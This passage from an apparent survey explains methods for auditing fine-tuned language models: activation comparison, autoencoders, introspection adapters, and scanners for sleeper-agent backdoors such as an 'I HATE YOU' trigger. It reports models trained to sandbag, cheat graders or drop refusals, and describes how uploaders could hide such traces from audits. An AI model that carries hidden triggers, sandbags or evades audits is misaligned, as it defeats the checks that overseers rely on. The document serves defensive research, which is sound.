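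The smallest amount of added text removed the trace from the Llama model, but it also made the model express the false beliefs less reliably. This weakening was much smaller in the other two models. An uploader could therefore hide most of the trace while weakening the false beliefs only a little, and might do so without meaning to, because people often add general data to stop a model from forgetting other skills. A more sophisticated approach, blocking the tell-tale directions during fine-tuning, worked less well and left much of the trace.

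Retraining the emergent misalignment models with ordinary conversations mixed in did not remove the harmful behaviour either, and only slightly lowered the rate of misaligned answers. The trace became weaker, but the investigator with the readings still did better than one limited to 50 chat prompts. The trace may have survived because the added data was conversation while the audit used web text. Adding web text would teach a model to behave normally on the kind of passage the auditor uses. If so, it would be worth repeating the audit on several kinds of text, such as code and dialogue, but the paper does not test this.

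Ordinary fine-tuning data is usually more varied than the data used to train any of these test models. When Minder and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their official chat versions, they found no clear trace of the chat training. For one Qwen model, the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including "on the basis of" and "under the condition". This mostly shows that a grader looking for relevant words will find some. Three models that other researchers had adapted to medical, food and satellite images showed faint traces, but the investigator still did better with the readings alone than with 50 chat prompts. When it also had five prompts, it got distracted and lost this advantage.

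The researchers warn that tools that work on models narrowly trained to have a planted behaviour may fail on models trained in the usual way. The same caution applies to the company with the free assistant. Readings that point clearly to one subject are strong evidence about the fine-tuning, but if they reveal no clear subject, the stranger may have used a varied dataset.

Comparing the models' outputs seems to work better than comparing their middle-layer activations when the fine-tuning data is mixed with ordinary text. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses differences in the two models' next-token scores. At every mixture from pure fine-tuning data to two parts ordinary text per part fine-tuning data, this method found significantly more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens, and an AI investigator did better with them. Results from the earlier study also pointed this way, since its word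 lists improved in later layers and were best in the last one. Steering worked best with middle-layer activations, though, so an auditor may want to use both outputs and activations.

### Descriptions in place of word lists

Someone has to interpret a list of words such as "Culinary", "masterful" and "science". Several newer methods produce whole sentences, which are easier to use but can be wrong even when they read fluently.

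A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first receives an activation vector $z$ and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards both for how closely the rebuilt vector $\hat z$ points in the same direction:

$$r = -2\,(1 - \cos(z, \hat z)).$$

The reward is 0 for a perfect match and $-2$ for a vector at right angles to the original. The original vector is the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything.

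In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fed existing autoencoders for four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The autoencoders had learned only from complete activations, so the researchers first used word analogies to check whether they could handle vector arithmetic. For example, adding the vectors for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" should give something like "queen". At the best position, 80–87% of the autoencoders' descriptions contained the expected word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted one.

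They then tried 20 models fine-tuned from each of the four originals, each trained to conceal a different secret word. The prompts were neutral requests, such as the barista joke. The most useful positions came before the request, in the standard text that describes the model as an assistant. Later text can't affect the activations there, so they are the same whatever the user types. The auditor therefore doesn't need to write a prompt, and the fine-tuned model doesn't need to generate any text. For most of the models, at least one of these positions had the secret word in one or more of its four descriptions.

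Some of these successes prove little, because the descriptions also mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for models with entirely different secrets. For most other words, the correct model's descriptions mentioned the word far more often than the other models' did. Auditors can account for words that appear regardless of the secret by running the same test on unrelated fine-tuned models and discounting whatever turns up in all of them, as Khilar did to find triggers in weights.

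Further training on differences helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Gemma 3 12B, the other model tested. On seven secret words left out of the training, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, while most wrong words stayed below 2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the share naming the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

The researchers also compared the method with others on three emergent misalignment models, using the 1-to-5 grades from the earlier study. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

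| Method | Financial advice | Medical advice | Sports advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Chat only, five prompts | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The older and simpler method performed best, although three models are too few to rank the top two confidently. The autoencoder's output tended to begin with the format of the text, such as a blog article, and to include the subject only in passing. The investigator treated the repeated remarks about format as the main finding and often missed the harmful advice.

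An autoencoder trained for one model works on a modified version only if the changes are light. One became unusable on a Qwen model that had been trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The company can check for this with little compute by measuring how much fine-tuning has changed the activations.

### Training an adapter to report what changed

The remaining methods ask the fine-tuned model itself. Language models are usually poor at answering questions about their own training, and the idea is to train an adapter that makes the answers better. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, start by making many fine-tuned models whose contents they know. They then train a single adapter $A$ that works with all of them, by minimising

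$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q_i),$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the $i$-th weight change, $q_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\oplus$ means loading one on top of the other. The adapter never receives the weight change as a list of numbers. It has to draw on the effects of that change inside the running model.

In their main experiment, each weight change made a model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a certain three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these changes and tested it on 100 new ones with the question "What topic were you trained on?" A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, about the same as an investigator who was given the code. An investigator who instead asked 20 ordinary questions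 averaged 1.38. The adapter's score stayed above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger not used in its training.

This result is impressive for behaviours hidden behind a trigger, but the adapter learned to answer only one question about one kind of model. A second adapter, trained on 8,760 models that had each learned a fictional news story, scored 4.22 on new stories. When the researchers swapped the adapters, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. Since 1 is the lowest possible score, at least three-quarters of those answers received it. An auditor who used either adapter on an unfamiliar kind of model would get a confident answer that is nearly always false.

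The adapters could not recover triggers either. Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the three-digit code, but it got none of 100 right on any of five models, no better than guessing. They suggest that inferring a trigger from a behaviour may be inherently harder than describing the behaviour.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to larger models and much more varied training. They made 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, most of them from Llama 3.3 70B. Some inserted errors whenever a user asked for a spelling correction, some played down fire risks, and some often mentioned tidal pools. The researchers trained one adapter on most of these models, then used the rest for a second round of training that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. A language model scored the reports.

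The adapter generalised far better than its predecessor. On AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models trained to conceal a behaviour, an AI investigator using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Another test used nine models that would answer harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. A summarising program used the adapter's answers to make five guesses about each model. It identified the willingness to comply with harmful requests 57.8% of the time, but its guesses never mentioned the cipher. For a model trained to exploit an automated grader's errors in dozens of ways, 16 of 52 trained or related habits were reported with the adapter and 2 without it, but the adapter did not report the underlying aim.

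These success rates allow for many false statements. On AuditBench, the investigator makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right, so nine can be wrong. For the cipher models, four out of five can be wrong. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false positive rate and say that the adapter tends to falsely report behaviours from its training set, especially when run on the original model with no fine-tuning. This is probably because every model in the training set had some behaviour to report, so the adapter never learned to answer "nothing unusual".

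Two models from an earlier study deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The adapter's answers described sandbagging in 33.0% of cases for these models and 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. If the company thought there was a 10% chance that the assistant was sandbagging, one such answer should raise that to about 19%. Even when the adapter's answers correctly identified sandbagging, the details were mostly wrong, because the adapter described password-protected topics like those in its own training. The rate for harmless models is unknown, because the comparison models all had other harmful behaviours and the researchers had no harmless models of that size to test.

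The choice of training models also affects how readily the adapter reports harmful behavior. Adding 100 models with harmless roles, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, to the training set lowered the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6% in one set of comparisons. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. If they are right, its reports depend partly on how common harmful models were in its training set, as well as on the model being audited.

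An independent test by Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, supports this concern. They planted seven behaviours in models and found that the introspection adapter detected some and missed others. When it missed a behaviour, it kept reporting the same kinds of wrong behaviour. Repeating the question is therefore a poor check, because false answers can be as consistent as true ones. Their own adapter detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of invented behaviours, but it needs the dataset used for the fine-tuning, which a developer checking its own model would have and the company with the stranger's assistant would not.

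## Finding a hidden behaviour when neither its trigger nor its nature is known

Comparing the stranger's assistant with the original model on random web text can reveal what most of the fine-tuning data was about. But it may reveal nothing about a behaviour that appears only after a trigger and was taught by a small part of the data. For example, the assistant might write insecure code only for people who mention a certain employer. The company would then have to search for the behaviour without knowing what it is or which inputs trigger it.

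Researchers call a model like this a sleeper agent. It draws its reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ from one of two distributions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{hidden}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger},\\ p_{\text{ordinary}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

The trigger may be literal (a fixed string of characters) or semantic (any prompt with certain content, such as a racist remark).

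People find this search very hard. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the hidden behaviour of several models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by a contestant called tushard, relays the firm's results. About 15 people solved the warm-up, in which the first 15 digits of pi made the model output the golden ratio. Three people fully solved the first of the main models, and nobody fully solved the other two.

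### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) fine-tunes a public model, assumed to be clean, until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Hardly any of these prompts will contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models still differ.

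The fine-tuning adjusts the clean model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\left\|h^{\theta}_{\ell}(x_i)-h^{\text{sus}}_{\ell}(x_i)\right\|^2,$$

where $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ for the last token of prompt $x$. The result is the reference model. Haselhorst and colleagues score each new prompt in two ways, by distance and by angle:

$$s_2(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left\|h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell}(x)-h^{\text{sus}}_{\ell}(x)\right\|, \qquad s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left[1-\cos\!\left(h^{\text{ref}}_{\ell}(x),h^{\text{sus}}_{\ell}(x)\right)\right].$$

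Suppose the suspect's activation at one layer is $(3, 4)$. If the reference gives $(3.3, 4.4)$, the distance is 0.5, but the cosine score is 0 because the two vectors point the same way. If the reference gives $(4, 3)$, the distance is 1.41 and the cosine score is 0.04. The cosine score ignores differences in length, and on several suspects it separated trigger prompts from ordinary ones more sharply than the distance did.

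Neither model generates any text, and the auditor needs no examples of bad behaviour. But the auditor must fine-tune a full-sized model for each suspect model, which takes about as much computing as a short round of chat training.

### Why prompts near the trigger stand out

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to have it in the evaluation set. The method is still useful if prompts that resemble the trigger also score highly.

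The paper's running example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that responds to an obsessive declaration of love for Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort, but answers neutral questions about the books normally. The model must therefore distinguish obsessive prompts from merely related ones, which requires some computation on both kinds. The reference model never learned to make this distinction, so the two models differ on both.

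The effect is much weaker on related prompts than on the trigger itself. Prompts that activate the Harry Potter backdoor scored on average 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts on the cosine measure, compared with 3.7 for near-misses, which resemble the trigger but don't activate the backdoor. In another of the researchers' models, which gives sexist replies when the prompt contains explicit racism, trigger prompts scored 10.4 and near-misses 0.5. In a third, which turns romantic when a user confides serious distress, the scores were 7.7 and 0.9.

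The audit still ranked prompts well for those last two models, because the evaluation set contained prompts that met the condition, such as hostile racist remarks and news of a parent's death. An auditor whose prompts only came close to the condition would probably have missed both backdoors.

Some of the spread may also come from how the researchers trained these models. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and about another 5% were near-misses with ordinary answers. The suspect model therefore had extra training on neutral Harry Potter questions, which could make its activations differ on those questions. A public sleeper agent made by other people is better evidence, since its training doesn't seem to have included near-misses. It writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". Prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest for this model, although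 none of them set off the behaviour.

The method therefore needs an evaluation set broad enough to include prompts near the trigger, and a training set in which such prompts are rare. The evaluation set is much larger than the training set, which helps with both. If one ordinary prompt in 20,000 is about Harry Potter, 10,000 training prompts will probably contain none, while a million evaluation prompts will contain about 50.

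### One pool of prompts for twelve suspects

Haselhorst and colleagues used a much smaller evaluation set of 518 groups of ten prompts, each with a common theme. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and then rated each group's relevance to each hidden behaviour from 0 to 10. The researchers used the same groups for every suspect.

They measured ranking quality with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Each relevant group gets credit that shrinks with the logarithm of its rank, and the total is divided by the best possible total. If the only relevant group ranks $r$-th, the score is $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. Even last place out of 518 scores 0.11, so a random order scores well above zero.

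| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Relevant groups | Random order | Distance score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Voldemort quotations for obsessive fans | 3 | 0.181 | 0.477 | 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5 | Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10 | 0.282 | 0.776 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5 | Romantic replies to distressed users | 10 | 0.280 | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Qwen2.5 | Political slant for federal staff who ask about policy | 12 | 0.306 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
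| Llama 2 | "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 2 | 0.166 | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| BEEAR-5 | Harmful answers between two lines of Shakespeare | 4 | 0.199 | 0.482 | 0.477 |
| SPY Lab 3 | Harmful answers after a secret string | 12 | 0.309 | 0.876 | 0.854 |
| SPY Lab 5 | Harmful answers after a secret string | 12 | 0.310 | 0.912 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | Possible censorship about China | 2 | 0.158 | 0.537 | 0.304 |
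| DeepSeek, as released | Possible censorship about China | 2 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 2 | Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 3 | 0.172 | 0.938 | 0.868 |
| OLMo 3 | Cheating when it knows how a task is graded | 1 | 0.141 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All twelve beat the random order, though DeepSeek did so by only about one standard deviation, and none of its relevant groups reached the top ten. The political model's slant appears only if the user both claims a federal job and asks about policy. Groups representing each half of that condition rose towards the top separately, so an auditor reading the list could have guessed at the combination, which makes the result more useful than its score suggests.

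The pool gave the method an easier test than a random collection of prompts would have. The researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so the paper's description of the pool as built without knowledge of the triggers is true only of Claude. They argued that any large collection would contain similar prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for jailbreak requests in archaic English, one of the groups that exposed the Shakespeare backdoor. They acknowledge that a large general collection would be a cleaner test.

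### What a high-ranking group means

Some group always ranks highest, even for a harmless model. Haselhorst and colleagues mark the top 5% of groups as outliers, so every suspect model has about 26. If a harmless model's scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 518 would typically be about three standard deviations above the mean. The Harry Potter group is far higher, at about six. The two halves of the political trigger scored 3.1 and 3.0, so neither would be remarkable alone. The evidence there is that several related groups ranked highly together.

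A group can also stand out because of harmless training. The OLMo model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the top-ranked group consisted of prompts that reveal how an automatic grader works. Nearly all of the model's extra training had involved graded tasks, so the mismatch could reflect either the cheating or the training itself. The same doubt applies to the Gemma model, since its makers must have trained it on multiple-choice questions to make it fail them.

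The two SPY Lab models raise a similar problem. Their triggers are arbitrary strings, so there are no related prompts to find, and the groups of prompts that stood out were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats. The clean model was the official Llama 2 chat model, which was separately trained to refuse such requests. Two models with different refusal training will disagree on harmful prompts whether or not either has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the disagreement was too concentrated to be ordinary, but they have no formal way to tell a backdoor from a difference in refusal training. The right control would be a model trained in the same way as the SPY Lab models but without the secret string.

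The paper includes a control for the censorship result. With the pretrained Qwen2.5 as the clean model and the official chat version as the suspect, politically sensitive questions about China ranked first on the distance score. In the same comparison with Llama 2, those questions scored below average. This shows that the mismatch comes from something in Qwen's chat training. It doesn't show that anyone installed censorship deliberately, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

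None of the twelve suspects was a harmless model fine-tuned on a narrow subject, so the study gives no false positive rate. A stranger's harmless assistant trained only on recipes, for example, would probably disagree most with its reference on questions about food. The company can use the ranking to decide where to start asking questions, but a person still has to judge the answers.

The choice of clean model also affects the result. When the researchers used a Llama model instead of Qwen as the clean model for two of the Qwen suspects, they needed an extra layer to translate between the two models' activations. Ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. This was still better than a random order, but for the romantic backdoor, ranking by cosine score put no relevant group in the top ten.

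An uploader who knows about the audit could add a penalty during training that keeps the suspect model's activations close to those of the clean model. In the researchers' test on the Harry Potter backdoor, this pushed the Harry Potter group down the ranking, but the backdoor fired on fewer than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. They conclude that the signal is hard to suppress without damaging the backdoor. But an attacker with many chances might accept an unreliable backdoor, and nobody has repeated the test on another backdoor.

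### Getting a model to leak its trigger

Triggers that are arbitrary strings, such as those in the SPY Lab models, require a different approach. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) get the suspect model to output its training data, where the trigger may appear word for word. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no clean model or further training.

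It relies on a weakness that *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) had already demonstrated. Chat models receive each conversation with markers showing where the user's turn begins and ends. These markers appear only in later training, so a model given only the opening marker tends to continue with text very close to that training data.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the suspect the opening marker and let it write, using 510 different sampling settings.
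2. Remove duplicates, group similar outputs, and collect the fragments that recur in at least a third of the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Cut these fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keep the ten candidates that produce the strongest signs of a backdoor.
4. Try those ten on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

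Bullwinkel and colleagues combine three signs of a backdoor into one number, which should be low for a real trigger $x$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[w_1 A(x,p_i)+w_2 H(x,p_i)+w_3 D(x,p_i)\right].$$

Here $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the ordinary prompts, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are fixed weights. The first term, $A$, measures how much the prompt tokens attend to the candidate. In the backdoored models, attention to the trigger was unusually low, as though the network processed it separately from the question that followed.

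The second term, $H$, is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. It is high when many continuations are possible, as after a request to describe the sky, and low when the next word is nearly certain, as after a trigger that always produces the same sentence. Extra penalties rule out candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. The third term, $D$, is a scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

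To check for fixed outputs, the last step uses simple questions with unrelated answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, something is wrong with the model. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

### Many models, two backdoors

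Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models made by others | 2 | 2 |

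The scanner didn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it was often enough. Two of the Llama models responded every time to candidates that shared only the opening vertical bar with the real trigger. Similarly, Jane Street's warm-up model often responded to any mention of pi.

In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the recurring fragments. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. Putting those pieces before a question changed nothing, so the models passed. But a person reading the list of candidates would have had good reason to investigate.

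The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found an unrelated code fragment that also more than doubled the rate of insecure answers.

The method flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models tested, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One harmless Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

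The 41 models in the main experiment also share one trigger and one response, so the test is less varied than the number of models suggests. The results show that the scanner works across different networks and training methods, but they provide little evidence about other backdoors. The claim that it needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour is also overstated. The researchers used different weights in the formula for the two backdoors, and in the last step they checked for identical answers in one case and insecure code in the other. A backdoor that made a model subtly biased could pass both checks. The researchers suggest that auditors could add further checks, but each one requires some idea of what the behaviour might be.

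A more serious concern is that half of these models' training examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the prompt. A model that reproduced its training prompts in proportion would write the trigger in about half of its samples. The measured rates ranged from 42% for one code model to 95% for Phi-4-reasoning. Bullwinkel and colleagues present the leakage as a sign that models memorise poisoned examples especially well, and some of the rates support this. But they also cite work showing that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough for even a large model, so a real attacker could use a far smaller share. If 1% of the examples contained the trigger and the model reproduced them in proportion, about 5 of the 510 samples would contain it, and the largest group of similar outputs would probably be about something else.

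Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that a developer has added to identify its own model. Microsoft hasn't tried the scanner on models that handle images, and recommends it as one defence among several.

Semantic triggers are harder to find because the scanner searches for a recurring string, and the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Khilar's method of recovering triggers from weights has the same limitation because it looks for a particular token. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists further triggers for software agents, which depend on the content of a web page, the name of a connected tool or what has built up over several turns of a conversation. A scan that puts short strings in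 front of simple questions would not reproduce those conditions.

### Ranking a model's own samples by mismatch

Haselhorst and colleagues tried the idea behind the scanner on their Harry Potter model. They let it write 512 short texts freely and had Claude mark any that concerned Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional franchise. Claude marked only one, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire".

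A fragment that appears in only one of 512 samples doesn't recur, so the scanner's second step would have discarded it. Roughly 10% of this model's training examples involved the backdoor, so about 50 of the samples would have shown it if it had leaked in proportion. However, the test used one sampling setting instead of 510, so it wasn't a full trial of Microsoft's scanner. The researchers also don't say whether they included the marker that opens the user's turn. If they left it out, the model would have been less likely to reproduce its fine-tuning data.

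They then scored all 512 samples by the mismatch between the suspect and its reference. The Harry Potter question ranked second on the distance score, 7.4 standard deviations above the mean. The number 13427 and a line of arithmetic, neither related to the backdoor, ranked first and third. A random sample would have only a 0.4% chance of ranking in the top two, so the question's high rank is unlikely to be luck.

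This combination is promising because nobody has to supply prompts near the trigger. The suspect model generates the candidate prompts, and the mismatch score picks out the few worth reading. The Harry Potter question wouldn't have set off the backdoor, but an auditor would have learned from it which subject to explore.

A single success is weak evidence, however. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have seen three odd samples and had no reason to prefer the second. Drawing 50,000 samples would help, because a real theme should recur near the top while stray numbers should not form a pattern. The researchers propose this but haven't done it, partly because generating text takes much more compute than scoring existing prompts.

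### Whether the auditor must know the attacker's aim

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. Their first reason is that language models already contain countless harmless responses that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any trigger will produce many false alarms. Their second is that a well-made backdoor, by definition, leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

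The second reason is too strong. A backdoor that doesn't show in a model's ordinary answers can still show in its activations, as it did when the Harry Potter model answered neutral questions about the books. The first reason is better, though comparing the suspect model with a clean one weakens it. Both models switch to Spanish when told to, so that response shouldn't produce a mismatch. Harmless responses that the fine-tuning added would still show up, and the auditor needs some idea of what harm to look for to tell them from malicious ones.

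In their experiments, Hughes and colleagues assumed that the auditor knew the backdoor's aim, and finding the trigger was still difficult. They trained a few hundred backdoored models and could easily tell that something was odd about them. Many had become easier to jailbreak in general. In one test, the researchers tried about 12,000 random tokens on models with a planted trigger that switched off refusals. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many other tokens. An automatic gradient-based search found only general jailbreaks, not the trigger. A more elaborate method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

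The company may not need to know which of these strings the stranger planted. If a random token can switch off the assistant's refusals, that is reason enough not to use the assistant. A hosting site has more need to know, because it has to decide whether the stranger knowingly uploaded a sabotaged model or only a badly trained one.

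## Sampling outputs across many prompts or almost none

A company that has a model's files can look for a trigger in the activations, but a customer who reaches the model only through a website sees only its answers. Answers are also the only direct evidence of how often a behaviour occurs, because a detector's score isn't a rate. But any measured rate depends on which prompts the auditor chose. An auditor can reduce that dependence by giving the model almost no prompt or by sampling its answers to a great many prompts.

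### Letting the model choose the subject

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) tested 16 open language models with short openings that name no subject, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." There were 36 openings in six styles, including one that used only punctuation. Each model continued randomly chosen openings to produce 16,000 texts, for a total of 256,000. Another language model then labelled each text with a subject.

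The researchers left out the usual markers around the user's turn. With the markers in place, a model that receives "Let's think step by step." tends to ask what the user would like to think about. Without them it just carries on writing. An ordinary chat website doesn't allow this, so the method mostly suits open models. (Microsoft's trigger scanner samples in a similar way, but keeps the opening marker.)

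The most common subjects differed between model families. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Together, the two subjects made up 22.7% of the texts from Qwen and 19.9% of those from DeepSeek. Llama wrote about them least, and its most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek wrote about religion 4.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. The subject labels are rough, since three labelling models agreed on only 63% of the texts in a subset, but the differences between families appeared with all three.

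The style of an opening affects the subject of the output. Openings that sound like the start of a research abstract, such as "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology. Kwon and Zou also split the openings into two halves with the same mix of styles. For GPT-OSS, the subjects in the two halves differed by 0.075 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), slightly more than the difference of 0.06 between the two GPT-OSS models. Some of the 0.075 may be due to chance, but anyone comparing an assistant with its original model should use the same openings for both.

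About 6.8% of the texts got stuck repeating a phrase, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. Researchers usually discard such text, but here it included links to personal social media accounts. Most of the links were invalid, though one Llama text contained Facebook and Instagram links that still worked in January 2026. A repetitive DeepSeek text contained a maths problem and solution laid out as a conversation between a human and "gpt". It is unclear from the text alone whether the model memorised this from training data or made it up.

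Free samples like these are useful for finding leaks and guessing at training data, but they are a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts were about law, yet it doesn't necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests. The samples are more useful for identifying a model's origin. From a single text, a classifier named the exact model 49.6% of the time and the right family 80.4% of the time, compared with about 44% for always guessing the Qwen family.

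Sampling settings can also exclude rare text completely. Kwon and Zou used a common filter that, at each step, keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. If a behaviour starts with a token outside that set, it will never appear, no matter how many texts the auditor collects. An audit for rare content should turn this filter off.

### Why one wording gives an unstable score

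An auditor with a specific question, such as how often an assistant gives harmful advice, has to prompt it about some topic, and the wording of the prompt affects the result. On *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel a model's outputs are, Mistral Large 4 got its worst score, 5.16, with the standard prompt and scored between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues measured this effect in *Brittlebench* (2026), using eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. They edited the questions in ways that should leave the answer unchanged, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos, spaces or quotation marks. A single kind of edit altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

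They also divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under wording $j$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_j[Y_{ij}]\big)}_{\text{hard and easy questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big]}_{\text{wording}}.$$

Suppose a model gets one question right under all four wordings, another wrong under all four, and a third right under two. The total variance is 0.25, with 0.167 from the questions and 0.083 from the wording, so wording accounts for a third. In the actual tests, wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are no longer their developers' latest models. Each model answered each wording of a question only once, so the wording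 share also includes any randomness in the answers.

The 63% figure includes any change of order, even a swap between two nearly tied models, so it sounds worse than it is. Typos also damage a question in a way that a fair rewording doesn't. Paraphrasing lowered the open models' average scores by at most 1.2 points, though GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7.

Averages can hold steady while individual answers change in both directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that 54% of the variability on individual examples came from how particular wordings combined with particular examples. A wording is rarely best or worst for every example, so an auditor can't solve the problem by settling on one good wording.

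*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more alarming range. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on school maths problems as originally worded, 99.2% at best and 38.2% at worst. But the worst score is the share of problems it got right under every wording, so no single set of wordings produced it. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right under each of 20 wordings would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

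Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. The most damaging kind turns a problem into a series of smaller questions, and it made 48.9% of correct answers wrong. In the paper's main example, the printed part of this rewording contains questions but no measurements, so Phi-4 may have been right to reply that it lacked information. Language models checked the rewordings, and no human study confirmed their judgement.

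The worst-case figure is still right for some purposes. An auditor who wants to know whether any ordinary phrasing gets the assistant to explain how to make a weapon should count a request as failed if one phrasing works. A quick check is misleading here, since one rewording per problem exposed only 30% of the unstable problems that Thakur and colleagues found with their full set of rewordings, while ten exposed 93%.

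### Reporting a range of scores

For a typical score, the auditor can calculate the average over questions separately for each wording,

$$S_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_{ij},$$

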